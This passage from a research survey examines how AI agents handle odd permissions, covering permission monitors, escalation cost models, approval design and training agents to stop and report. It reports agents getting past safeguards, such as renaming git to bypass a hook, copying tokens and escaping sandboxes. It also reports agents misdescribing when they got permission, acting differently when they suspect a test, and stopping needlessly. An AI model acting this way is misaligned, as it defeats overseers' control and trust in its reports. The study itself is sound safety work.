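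Agents may also find a route that no rule covers. In an airline test without Soteria, GPT-5.4-mini upgraded a reservation to business class and then cancelled it, since business class reservations qualify for cancellation. He and colleagues describe this as a workaround that violates the airline's policy. Yet their cancellation rule accepts any unflown reservation that an earlier lookup showed as business class. An agent that upgraded the reservation and then looked it up again would pass, so here too the permissions forbid an outcome by one route and allow it by another. Similarly, two of the rules for terminal commands search the text for "rm", the Unix command for deleting files, although a program can delete files without it.

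When the monitor blocks a call, Soteria shows the model the remaining steps of its plan. If none of those steps can advance the task, the model falls back on its own reasoning. Soteria enforces the block but does not ensure that the agent reports the problem.

### Tasks completed with and without each system

The table shows which faults each system addresses and how it affected ordinary task completion. The rows come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the systems.

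| System | Wrong requester | Wrong target | Missing observation | Tasks completed, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScopeGate | No | If the right values fit on a list | No | Not measured |
| MCP proxy | By the agent's role only | No | No | Llama 73.6% → 82.1%; Qwen 59.3% → 48.6%; Haiku 16.4% → 18.6% |
| CaMeL | For text from outsiders | If a policy restricts the value's source | No | 66.3% → 43.1% |
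| ToolFence | For text from outsiders | Unless the user names it | No | 66.3% → 64.3% |
| Intent certificates | For text from outsiders | Unless the user names it | Partly, through the preflight | None of 108 completed without review |
| Soteria | If a rule checks it | If a rule checks it | Yes | Airline 64.0% → 88.0%; retail 53.5% → 90.4%; office and file tasks 30.2% → 18.6% |

Most of these systems treat users as entitled to whatever they request. For the employee who asks for everyone's salaries, ToolFence would list the salary query as part of the task. Soteria's retail rules are an exception, because one requires an order to belong to the logged-in customer. The other systems need something like the intersection rule to account for the user's own permissions.

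Soteria's figures in the table are for Claude Opus 4.6, which completed many more airline and retail tasks with the system than without it. He and colleagues attribute this to the plan, which tells the model which change to make and when. Without the plan, the model often gathered everything it needed and then transferred the customer to a human. On the office and file tasks, the model completed 8 of 43 with Soteria and 13 without it, but only 5 of those 13 followed the rules.

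The advantage was less clear with a weaker model. Over five runs of the airline tasks with GPT-5.4-mini, Soteria completed an average of 50.8% of tasks without a violation. AgentSpec, which checks rules but doesn't plan, averaged 48.0%, and the confidence intervals overlapped. Soteria had fewer planning attempts in these runs than in the main test. Planning also raised the average cost of an airline task with Opus 4.6 from $0.32 to $0.80.

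Soteria recorded no violations in any of its main tests, but this result covers only the rules that people wrote. Writing them took a few hours for each benchmark. While auditing the results, He and colleagues corrected some rules and added others. A company with hundreds of tools would have to write more rules and update them as the tools changed.

### Limits that do not reach the service

An organisation could combine several of these systems, but a restriction set in one can fail to carry over to another. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, a user allows an agent to send one particular summary to Alice. The policy records this correctly, but the credential issued for the task gives the agent general permission to send mail. The mail service would accept this credential and let the agent send anything to anyone. To prevent this, the credentials and checks together must in practice allow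 only what the approved policy permits.

Separate checks can also allow an action to happen more than once when the user wanted it only once. Suppose a user authorizes the purchase of one item, and the agent gives two sub-agents permission to buy one each. Each stays within its limit, but together they buy two. Zhou and Zhang recommend a shared record in which a sub-agent reserves the purchase before making it. The system must check the remaining allowance and reserve it in a single step, so that two sub-agents cannot both reserve the same purchase.

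Zhou and Zhang also warn that restricting the form of an answer does not determine what the answer may authorize. A separate reader that replies only "yes" or "no" can confirm that account 48213 is Maria Lopez's duplicate, but permission to delete the account must still come from someone entitled to give it.

Timeouts are especially hard to handle when an agent lacks read access. If a deletion request times out, the service may or may not have carried it out. An agent with read access could check for the record before retrying, but one without it has to rely on the service to report what happened. Until the service reports the outcome, Zhou and Zhang's approach treats it as unknown and keeps the agent's single permitted use reserved.

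## When stopping is worth its cost

Software can pause a doubtful action, but a person often has to decide what happens next. *Escalating* means stopping the action, reporting the problem to someone with authority to resolve it, and waiting. This takes that person's time and delays the task. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), which describes the behaviour Anthropic wants from its models, treats excessive caution as a risk just as real as harm. An agent may encounter many *permission anomalies*, signs that its permissions may not be what their owner intended, and not all of them are worth stopping for.

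### Comparing the costs

Let q be the probability that going ahead is a mistake, L the loss the mistake would cause, and c the cost of asking, including the delay. If asking always prevents the mistake, the agent should ask when

q × L > c

*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) states the same rule in terms of confidence. An agent should escalate when its probability of being right is below 1 − c/L. The paper proves that this is the only threshold that minimizes expected cost, provided the agent's estimates are accurate.

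For the request to delete Maria Lopez's duplicate account, suppose for illustration that the agent receives a wrong account number 2% of the time, permanently deleting the wrong account costs $2,000, and asking the manager costs $5. Going ahead without asking has an expected loss of 0.02 × $2,000 = $40, so the agent should ask. It would need to be at least 99.75% sure it had the right account to skip the question.

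L is lower when mistakes can be reversed. Suppose the service can restore a deleted account within 48 hours for $100, and people notice 90% of mistakes in time. The average loss per mistake is then 0.9 × $100 + 0.1 × $2,000 = $290, and the expected loss from going ahead is $5.80, so asking is still barely worthwhile. If the service also notifies the account's owner, and people notice 99% of mistakes in time, the expected loss falls to $2.38 and the agent should go ahead. In a longer task, L should also include later consequences, because an early irreversible step can limit every later correction, as *Designing for Doubt* (2026) points out.

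A cheap check can sometimes replace the question to the manager. Suppose a separate reader tells the agent whether the account is the duplicate, and is right 95% of the time. A "yes" lowers the chance of a wrong account from 2% to about 0.1%, and a "no" raises it to about 28%. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) proves that such a check is worthless unless its answer could change the decision. Here the answer can do so only if the loss from a wrong account is between about $18 and $4,660. Below that range the agent should go ahead even after a "no", and above it the agent should ask the manager even after a "yes". For a loss of $2,000, the check is worth up to $2.66.

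These comparisons apply only to actions the agent is authorized to take. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) rules out any external action while its authorization is unknown, but still lets the agent ask for authorization. In the Maria Lopez case, the manager may delete the account and has asked for the deletion, so the doubt is about the target and the agent can make the comparison. When a file is read-only but the agent could unlock it, the doubt is whether the owner allows the change, so the agent should ask, however small the expected loss.

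The rule also depends on a good estimate of q, which models may not provide. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju had eight models predict recorded human decisions, such as loan approvals, and choose whether to act on each prediction or escalate it. When told how accurate a prediction was likely to be, GPT-5-mini tended to act once that accuracy passed about 53%, while GPT-5-nano tended to escalate until it reached about 91%. The models' implied estimates of their own accuracy averaged between 76% and 97%, while their actual accuracy averaged 75% to 80%.

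When the researchers told GPT-5-mini that a wrong answer was four times as bad as escalating, and let it reason for longer, its share of correct choices rose from 64.7% to 87.1%. None of the models tested is among the newest, and newer ones may judge their own accuracy better. But deleting the account requires 99.75% confidence, so an estimate that is off by even one percentage point is useless there. An owner with records of past mistakes could use them to set a rule for each kind of action.

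### When most anomalies are harmless

Suppose a company's agents meet 1,000 permission anomalies, of which 10 are dangerous. A detector catches 90% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 5% of the rest:

0.90 × 10 + 0.05 × 990 = 9 + 49.5 ≈ 59 alarms

Only 9 of the 59 alarms are real, because harmless anomalies are so much more common than dangerous ones.

The alarms may still be worth raising, because at $5 per alarm they cost about $293 and could prevent nine losses of $2,000 each. Asking about the remaining 941 anomalies would cost about $4,700 more and catch only the one dangerous case the detector missed.

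Reducing false alarms would improve the alarms' credibility more than catching the last dangerous case. If the detector caught all ten dangerous anomalies, the share of alarms that are real would rise only from 15% to 17%. If it instead flagged only 1% of the harmless ones, it would raise about 19 alarms, and nearly half would be real.

### Reviewers who miss the danger

The calculations so far assume that the person who answers catches every mistake, which Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives reason to doubt. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for coding sessions in which one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode, which replaces most prompts with a classifier, blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic makes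 the product, and the testers may have been less careful in a test environment than with their own code. Still, Claude Code's ordinary users approve 97% of permission prompts.

If a reviewer catches a share d of mistakes, asking is worthwhile only when

d × q × L > c

With d = 0.136, asking about Maria Lopez's account prevents 0.136 × $40 = $5.44 of expected loss, barely more than the question costs. With d = 0.05, it prevents only $2. The deletion is still just as risky, so the owner would need another safeguard, such as recoverable deletion.

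More questions can also make each answer less reliable. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who makes no mistakes on the first 25 requests, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further request, down to 20%. On a set of 125 actions, mostly hard cases, escalating everything let 57% of the dangerous actions through, compared with 42% when only 64% of the actions were escalated. An attacker could exploit this by hiding a malicious action among many harmless ones that need approval. The result follows from the assumption that reviewers tire, which Turan did not test on people. Anthropic's testers did get worse over a session, but they missed most of the dangerous commands even at the start.

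### Rules that users write in advance

An owner might avoid repeated questions by deciding beforehand what an agent may do. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this in August 2026 with 113 people who had no professional software background. Each supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Seven of these actions, such as reading bank transactions or buying an airport lounge pass, went beyond the assigned task.

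The first group approved or refused every action. The second ruled only on the actions a model escalated, which included all seven extra ones. The third first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information.

| | Approve each action | Model review | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
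| Extra actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Extra actions approved when the participant was asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time, including setting rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

People who wrote their own rules blocked the fewest extra actions. After statistical adjustment, their rate was 20.1 percentage points lower than that of the group asked to approve each action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). The 14.5-point gap with the model-review group was not statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. Writing rules led to fewer prompts than approving each action, but did not reliably save time.

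The main reason is that participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left them to make those decisions later. They approved 133 of the 148 extra actions that went ahead in this group, and the other 15 ran under an "allow" rule. The assigned task didn't require private information, so a "never" rule for that information would not have interfered with it, but 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask".

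An approval was not necessarily a mistake. When the assistant asked to call the airport to confirm the flight, all 31 people it asked agreed, and some may have welcomed the call. Participants also approved 24 of 56 prompts for extra actions that they had said beforehand the assistant should never take, which is stronger evidence of careless approval. The study cannot show why people with their own rules approved more. They saw prompts only for categories they had set to "ask", and nobody was risking real money or data.

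Yan suggests that an interface should show users how often an "ask" rule will interrupt them and offer narrower rules based on their earlier answers. For example, someone who keeps approving messages to one colleague could allow those and still review messages to strangers. An agent should refuse some actions without asking, so *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) adds "refuse" to the choice between executing and asking. Anthropic's auto mode similarly never approves sending code or secrets to an outside destination, and organisations can add prohibitions that hold even when a user requests the action.

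### Models as policy gates

A model can check each tool call against rules like these, but vague rules produce many false alarms. *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (Beno, November 2026) tested 22 "decision models", which return probabilities instead of text, and two general models. The models judged synthetic tool calls against rules such as "permanently deletes data". Some of the calls looked harmful but weren't, such as a dry run or a deletion command quoted in a note.

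Beno compared one-sentence rules with longer versions that added examples and counterexamples. With the longer rules, the model Jev 1.14 detected 98.2% of rule matches, up from 89.3%, and interrupted 12 of 252 harmless actions (4.8%), down from 77 (30.6%). All 23 models that Beno tested both ways detected more matches with the longer rules, and 21 had fewer false positives. On scenarios written later, Jev's needless interruptions fell from 15 to 4 out of 60. The short rules caused so many interruptions partly because the gate checked 23 rules for each action, and a false match on any one of them was enough to interrupt it.

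If the same rates held for the 990 harmless anomalies in the earlier example, the short rules would produce about 303 false alarms and the longer ones about 48. Even with the longer rules, most alarms would still be false.

Beno's company, Agent Approve, makes such a gate. The study used no real tool calls, and models wrote and labelled the cases. The labels followed the fuller rules, so some apparent errors under the short rules may have been reasonable readings of a vague sentence. Like ScopeGate, a gate that checks only the call cannot determine whether account 48213 is the right one to delete.

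Results on real calls are mixed too. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version of its classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 calls from employees' sessions and missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone too far.

### Counting both errors

In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) looked for complaints about agents that ask too little or too much. They used a model to search 163,487 Reddit posts and found 6,623 accounts of agents handling a delegated task in ways the user did not expect. In 276 of these, the agent took a consequential step without asking (under-escalation), and in 81 it asked when it should have proceeded (over-escalation).

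These counts include examples of both errors, but they don't establish that under-escalation is 3.4 times as common, because nobody counted how often agents asked appropriately or rightly went ahead. People are probably more likely to post about a deleted database than about an unnecessary question, which would inflate the under-escalation count. But they can't report an agent's failure to ask if they never noticed its effects, which would reduce that count.

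Mittal and colleagues also surveyed 73 experienced users, each of whom rated a few types of failure. The number of Reddit reports of each type barely correlated with the share of users who had experienced it. Users rated over-escalation among the least serious failures, at 1.93 on a five-point scale, and rated under-escalation as more serious and harder to notice than average. These ratings support asking when a mistake would be serious. In AuthorizationBench, agents also overstepped less often in runs where they asked first, though asking may not have caused the difference. But a user who considers one unnecessary question trivial may stop reading them after the fiftieth.

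The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports Anthropic's finding that Claude Code pauses for questions during complex tasks more often than people interrupt it. That could reflect good judgement or needless caution, since how often an agent asks doesn't show whether it asks at the right time.

### What to include in an escalation

People can judge a request only if they can see what it would do. Zhong and colleagues studied 290 reports of file misuse, and users' review of actions played a part in 105 of them. In 80 of those 105, users had switched to approving everything automatically. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. A prompt to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows everything in that script to run.

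Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of its permission prompts. Plans may be easier to judge because they describe what the agent's actions are meant to achieve, although users may also reject them as a matter of taste.

A useful escalation about Maria Lopez's account would contain four things:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| The action withheld | Delete customer account 48213. The account is unchanged. |
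| The permission that looks wrong | The agent may delete customer accounts but may not open them. |
| The possible readings | Somebody forgot to grant read access, or the agent should delete only accounts that a person has already checked. |
| The smallest grant that would settle it | Permission to read the name and status of account 48213 for one hour. Confirmation from someone who can already see the account would also do. |

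Listing both readings matters because an administrator who sees only "permission denied" may take it for a fault and fix it by granting far too much access. Agents can make the same mistake. Anthropic describes one that had to set up read-only access to billing and chose a role with full administrative control, but auto mode blocked the action.

The harness should fill in the action and the permission in the message from its own records, since the agent's description may be wrong. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that human review is meaningful only if the reviewer can see what is happening independently of the agent. The message could link to the account if the recipient is allowed to open it. If 40 deletions raise the same doubt about read access, one message about the permission is better than 40, although somebody still has to confirm each account.

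### Who should answer, and what happens meanwhile

The agent should send its message to someone who can resolve the doubt. The manager can confirm which account to delete, but it may take an administrator to change what the agent can read. The employee who asks for everyone's salaries cannot approve that request. Whoever controls access to the HR database should decide, and the agent should tell the employee that the task is waiting without revealing anything they aren't allowed to see.

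An unattended agent might wait all night for an answer, so it should leave the doubtful action undone, carry on with any work that does not depend on it, and record what it withheld and why. *Designing for Doubt* warns that an agent that silently proceeds leaves no trace of the assumption it made, so nobody can review that assumption later.

An agent system should not treat silence as approval. *Research-Native by Construction* (2026) describes a system for scientific agents that never approves permission requests automatically, even in its most autonomous setting. When Anthropic's auto mode blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer path without working around the block. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the harness escalates to the user, or ends the run if no user is available.

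Ending a run can leave a task half finished. An agent that moves records between systems should therefore save a list of what it has copied and keep the originals until someone answers. Waiting can also cause harm, for example when a disk is filling up. For such cases, the owner should specify in advance a reversible step the agent may take, such as pausing the job that is filling the disk.

### Approving one action

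*Approval Laundering* (Wang, 2026) states the basic requirement for any approval, which is that the system must carry out the same action the person approved. A manager who approves the deletion of account 48213 has considered that account, in its current state, for a particular reason. If the system treats the approval as permission to delete accounts in general, it has created ambient authority, and the next deletion with a wrong account number will go through without anyone reviewing it.

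Auto mode's classifier made a similar mistake. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but treated something the user had said or approved earlier as consent. For instance, a user's request to "clean up the PR" did not authorize the agent to overwrite the project's shared history.

*Research-Native by Construction* describes a system that guards against mismatched answers by giving each question an identifier, computed from the decision and the choices offered, and rejecting any reply whose identifier does not match. If a reply is ambiguous, the system asks again rather than guessing, because asking again does much less harm than misreading an answer about something irreversible.

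An approval should cover one call, with its exact target and arguments, and expire after use. The system should check that the target has not changed in a way that matters. If the manager approves deleting account 48213 and Maria Lopez then places an order through it, the agent should ask again.

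## Training agents to stop and report

Approval rules and monitors handle problems that somebody anticipated. When an agent meets a permission anomaly that no rule covers, whether it stops depends on the model, and developers shape the model mainly through training. Much of this training is *reinforcement learning*, in which the model attempts many tasks and an algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If stopping always earns a low score, the model will learn not to stop.

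To stop well, an agent has to notice an anomaly, judge whether the owner intended it, and report it accurately. It can do some of these and fail at the rest. In an audit by Lim and Neo, GPT-5.6 Terra noticed a file's second protection and correctly judged it to be deliberate, but removed it anyway. *The Agent Knew* (2026) includes a run in which an agent stopped a computing cluster, got permission afterwards, and then wrote that it had "requested and obtained permission", as if the permission had come first. In another run, an agent got round a lock on a file when it should have stopped, but honestly disclosed both the refusal and the workaround.

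### Experiments on when to ask for help

In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) trained a model to ask for help selectively. They built 300 programming and database tasks, each with three to five "blockers", or pieces of missing, ambiguous or contradictory information. In one database task, the agent must count "quick pit stops" without a definition of "quick". The agent can ask a simulated person questions, but the person supplies the missing information only if a question targets a blocker.

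Most blockers become apparent only after the agent starts work. In the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked questions about 61% of the blockers when it could explore the database, but only 11% when it had just the task description. It solved 90.7% of these tasks in at least one of three attempts when given all the information, but only 39.3% when it had to decide what to ask. In 45% of what the researchers classed as alignment failures, Claude acknowledged in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway. Newer models may do better.

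The benchmark scores questions by precision P, the share that target a blocker, and recall R, the share of blockers that the agent resolves:

Ask-F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

An agent that resolves four of five blockers by asking 50 questions has a recall of 80% but a precision of only 8%, so it scores 14.5%.

Trinh and colleagues trained Qwen3 32B, a mid-sized open model, on 120 tasks and tested it on 30 others in each field. During training, the model gained 0.3 points for each question that targeted a blocker and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end of a task, they added the share of blockers it had found to its score. Precision, recall and the share of tasks solved all rose. Training on database tasks also improved the model's questions in programming, and training on programming tasks improved its questions about databases, though by less than training in the same field.

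These rewards strongly favour asking. In a task with four blockers, finding one earns 0.3 points at once and 0.25 at the end, while a bad question loses 0.1. Asking therefore raises the expected reward whenever the chance of finding a blocker is above about 15%. Every task contains blockers, so the model is never trained on a task where it should ask nothing. An agent with this training might stop too often in ordinary use, where most permission anomalies are harmless. The transfer between fields is also less general than it seems, because both fields had the same kinds of blocker and the same tool for asking.

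In *Learning When to Act or Refuse*, Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues (2026) trained agents to refuse unsafe steps. Their method, MOSAIC, lets the model write a safety check before it acts, which covers issues such as irreversible effects and changes to permissions. The model can then act, ask the user for clarification, or end the task by refusing with a justification.

The model makes four attempts at each training task, and a judge model compares every pair and picks the safer and more appropriate attempt. Each attempt scores one point per win and half a point per tie, with adjustments for format and length. Comparing whole attempts lets the judge favor an agent that refuses a planted instruction immediately over one that follows it for several steps and then gives up.

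Agarwal and colleagues trained three small models this way and tested them on AgentHarm, a separate benchmark that pairs harmful tasks with harmless ones that differ only in intent. The table shows results before and after training.

| Model | Harm score (lower is better) | Harmful tasks refused | Harmless tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.18 → 0.09 | 74% → 87% | 13% → 15% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 0.09 → 0.08 | 86% → 89% | 13% → 23% |
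| Phi-4 | 0.06 → 0.09 | 94% → 88% | 43% → 19% |

After training, Qwen2.5 distinguished harmful tasks from harmless ones more accurately. Qwen3 mostly refused more tasks of both kinds, and the gap between its refusal rates for harmful and harmless tasks shrank from 73 to 66 percentage points. Phi-4, which had refused far too often, refused less but caused somewhat more harm. The effect of the same training therefore depended on how each model behaved beforehand. To see this, a developer would need to measure both how often a model refuses harmless tasks and how often it carries out harmful ones.

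Other experiments concern clarifying questions. *SpeakRL* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning on when and what to ask raised a model's success rate by 80%. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) describes training on question-answering tasks in which a fixed model plays the user and the agent may ask up to three questions. In robotics, *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) reports that a learned policy for calling a human supervisor did better than fixed thresholds and reduced the supervisor's perceived workload. The policy estimates how well the robot would do alone and how much the supervisor's help would improve the result. An agent needs to make a similar distinction, because it doesn't help to ask someone who also cannot see the account.

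None of these experiments trained agents on permission anomalies. In one HiL-Bench blocker, two sources conflict on whether administrators have a special privilege, but the conflict is about the software the agent is writing, not the agent's own permissions.

### A design for permission anomalies

The following is a proposed design, which no published study appears to have carried out. It uses matched tasks in which the same odd permissions are deliberate in one version and a mistake in another. For Maria Lopez's duplicate account, the agent would always receive the same request, the right to delete accounts and no right to open them. Only a description of its role, which it has to look up, would differ:

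| What the role description states | Right response |
|---|---|
| A supervisor checks each account number before the agent receives it | Delete the account |
| The agent opens each account to check it before deleting it | Stop and report the missing read access |
| Nothing about checks | Ask, unless a mistake would be cheap to undo |

An agent fails the first version if it always stops and the second if it never does. Scoring is also simple, because the designers decide in advance what the owner wanted.

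Qu and colleagues used matched prompts to test agents with and without a passage stating the agents' limits. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) suggests that Claude Code was matching that passage instead of working out the limits from the task. Training could teach the same shortcut if the evidence always appeared in the same place or in the same words, so designers should vary both.

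Developers should also keep some kinds of anomaly out of training and use them only for testing. An agent could train on blind writes and read-only files, then be tested on a blocked editor with an open shell, or on access that expires halfway through a job. If it does well only on the kinds it trained on, it has learned to recognise those particular problems and will probably miss new ones.

A drawback of matched pairs is that half of the anomalies in training are mistakes. Suppose the agent learns a sign that is nine times as common in mistakes as in deliberate restrictions. In training, an anomaly with this sign is a mistake 90% of the time. If only 10 in 1,000 anomalies are mistakes in ordinary use, the probability falls to about 8%. An 8% chance may still justify asking before an irreversible deletion, but an agent that acts as if the chance were 90% will stop far too often. Training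 should therefore end with a realistic mix of anomalies that includes many harmless access denials. Sharma and Grossman note that access denials are expected in normal operation.

Penalties are hard to set. If a wrong deletion costs $2,000 and a question costs $5, a needless stop should cost the agent 1/400 as much as a wrong deletion. But then an agent that stops every time loses almost nothing, and training does little to correct it. A better approach might be to train the judgement separately from the decision. The agent would state a probability q that the permission is a mistake, and lose (1 − q)² points if it is and q² if it is not. If the true probability is p, the expected loss is

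p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²

which is smallest when q = p. The agent does best by giving its honest estimate, and the harness can weigh that estimate against the costs of the particular action. Harmless anomalies then matter in training, since overestimating the danger loses points.

The agent's report should be scored separately. Software can compare it with the harness's log to check that the agent named the right permission, left the object unchanged and gave events in the right order. This would catch the agent that presented later approval as earlier permission. The test should also continue after the report. In one of Lim and Neo's audits, DeepSeek V4 Pro used a colleague's account to submit a code change. When the user objected and asked whether it could withdraw the change, the agent withdrew it using the colleague's account again.

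The training environment must not let the agent earn points dishonestly. An agent that gets credit for obtaining approval might learn to forge it. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (2026) describes DeepSeek's system for running agents during training, which has access rules against forging user requests through internal channels and searching logs for leftover answers. The rules apply even when the agent has full administrator rights inside its environment, but the system's developers warn that they address only part of the problem.

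### What developers ask of their models

Anthropic already asks for much of this behaviour in Claude's constitution. It asks Claude to take special care with destructive actions, because the moment just before one is usually when pausing for confirmation is most worth the delay. If Claude cannot see a way to do a task as specified, it should report this rather than bypass a safeguard. Anthropic also asks Claude to behave consistently whether or not it suspects a test, as cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*.

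System cards, in which developers report tests of their models, show that models do not always comply. Lim and Neo quote two examples from 2026. When a hook, a small program that checks commands before they run, blocked the version-control tool git, Claude Mythos 5 got past the hook by giving git another name. GPT-5.6 Sol copied access tokens to a remote machine to restart a stalled job, although the user had asked only to keep the job alive.

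A later card covering Mythos 5.1 describes cases in which the model worked around broken permission hooks to finish a user's task, and sometimes overstated what the user had authorized. Anthropic found this in fewer than 0.01% of the completions it monitored. A broken hook is a permission anomaly because the agent cannot tell from the failure whether its owner would have allowed the action. The low rate is reassuring, but most completions probably involve no broken hook, so it would be more useful to know how often the model works around a hook when one is broken.

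### Rewards for finishing the task

Training that rewards agents for finishing work could undo their training to stop. Reid and colleagues attribute much of agents' ability to reinforcement learning on tasks whose results software can check. A program can test whether a new feature works, but it cannot easily test whether the owner would have wanted the agent to stop. *SNARE* (2026) points out that such a program may also miss an unauthorized step.

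According to Lim and Neo, Moonshot reported "excessive proactiveness" in Kimi K3, including unexpected decisions when the model met minor problems or unclear instructions. The company speculated that training on long tasks was the cause. Lim and Neo's own audits found a similar tendency. When the simulated user only asked questions, Kimi K3 changed files in 31 of 100 audits, compared with 15 for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 6 for GPT-5.6 Terra. It was also the only one of the three that still overrode a locked file after a written rule forbade this.

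This evidence fits Moonshot's explanation but does not test it. A test would require comparing versions of Kimi K3 trained with and without long tasks. The models also don't rank consistently, since GPT-5.6 Terra rarely acted when only asked a question but overrode locks more often than the other models when no rule forbade it.

Developers can reward justified stops as well as finished work. The HiL-Bench results are encouraging because the model both asked better questions and solved more tasks. But in that benchmark, the agent had to ask in order to finish. An agent that reports a mistaken permission may have to leave its task unfinished and lose the reward for finishing. If a justified stop receives less reward than finishing by an unauthorized route that the grader overlooks, training will favour the unauthorized route.

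### Fewer violations, more suspicion

Two versions of Claude Mythos provide the clearest sign that a developer can reduce such behaviour. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026, Help Net Security) reports that in tests in a deliberately weakened sandbox, Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, and Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1%. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) also reports that Mythos 5.2 has a lower tendency to escape.

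A fall this large suggests that greater ability doesn't inevitably lead to overstepping. It doesn't show that training to stop and report caused the improvement, because successive models differ in many ways. The figures also count only what the models used, so a model that gave up without telling anyone would score as well as one that explained the problem.

Mythos 5.2 also voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models, which according to Pogorelec makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. Anthropic looked for signs of this suspicion in the model's internal activity too. cheema reports that a judge found Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test, and let this affect a substantive choice, in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about how much this changes the model's behaviour, or in which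 direction.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment in an environment that tempts models to take a forbidden shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a sentence stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For Fable 5.1, the rates were 57% and 53%. The result also bears on Claude Mythos 5.2, since the two 5.2 models are the same underlying model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). peralice calls the work tentative, and it tested an unusually obvious cue in one environment. Still, part of the fall from 39% to 3.1% could reflect better behaviour when a model suspects it is being tested. Test awareness is unlikely to explain the whole fall, since Claude Opus 5.5 had a similar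 rate of 3.3% and showed signs of test awareness in only 36% of its audit transcripts.

Believing that a situation is unreal can also make a model less careful. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the real internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in a separate test, Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. The UK AI Security Institute ran that test and had enabled internet access on purpose.

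Permission anomalies are especially likely to make an agent suspect a test, because a strange lock looks like something a tester would plant. In Lim and Neo's audits, Kimi K3 raised the possibility that the lock on a file was a "test/sandbox mechanism". If an agent meets odd permissions mainly in training, it may learn to treat them as a sign of a test and stop only when it suspects one. Developers can reduce this risk by taking anomalies from real system logs and continuing real sessions, as Lim and Neo did. Developers can also run the same task with and without a hint that it is a test, as peralice did, and treat any difference in the agent's behavior as a failure of the training. They still need to check what agents do in real use.

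### Anomalies staged by an attacker

If agents stop whenever permissions look wrong, an attacker could halt a company's work by faking a permissions problem. For example, the attacker could leave a note in a shared folder claiming that an administrator is reviewing all access and that agents must wait. *The Law of Stop* (2026) describes an agent that obeyed a stranger who had changed his display name to match the owner's. The agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges.

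That agent deleted files and transferred privileges, which are consequential actions that need separate authorization. An agent trained to escalate should have done neither. Escalation is safer because it leaves things as they are and sends a message to a person specified in the harness in advance, never to someone named in the suspicious text.

Training can reduce the remaining risk by including staged anomalies where the agent should carry on. The agent should give weight to refusals from the service and to the harness's record of the agent's permissions, and very little to claims in documents that strangers can edit. If an attacker has actually changed the permissions, the agent should stop, because somebody needs to find out how that happened.

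An attacker could still cause many small delays. The file system that Zhong and colleagues built limits each delay by asking the user about an undecided access and denying it if no answer comes in time. Frequent alarms would still tire the people who answer them, so the harness should also limit how often one source can trigger them.

### What a learned habit cannot guarantee

*The Law of Stop* argues that instructions and training alone cannot reliably enforce someone's authority to stop an agent. Testing cannot remove this concern, because it can only put an upper limit on how often an agent fails. To be 95% confident that an agent overrides a restriction less than once in 1,000 times, a developer would need about 3,000 independent tests with no failures. Even then, the result would hold only for situations like those tested, and an attacker can look for others where the agent fails.

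For irreversible actions, the owner needs a block outside the model, such as a monitor that rejects any attempt to delete something the agent hasn't read. Training is still useful because the agent can then explain the block to the right person instead of looking for a way around it, and may notice anomalies that the monitor's rules don't cover.

The habit can also change when a developer updates the model. A newer version can be worse in some respects, and Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 as less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. An owner who relies on an agent's reports should repeat the tests with each new version, even if the permissions have not changed.
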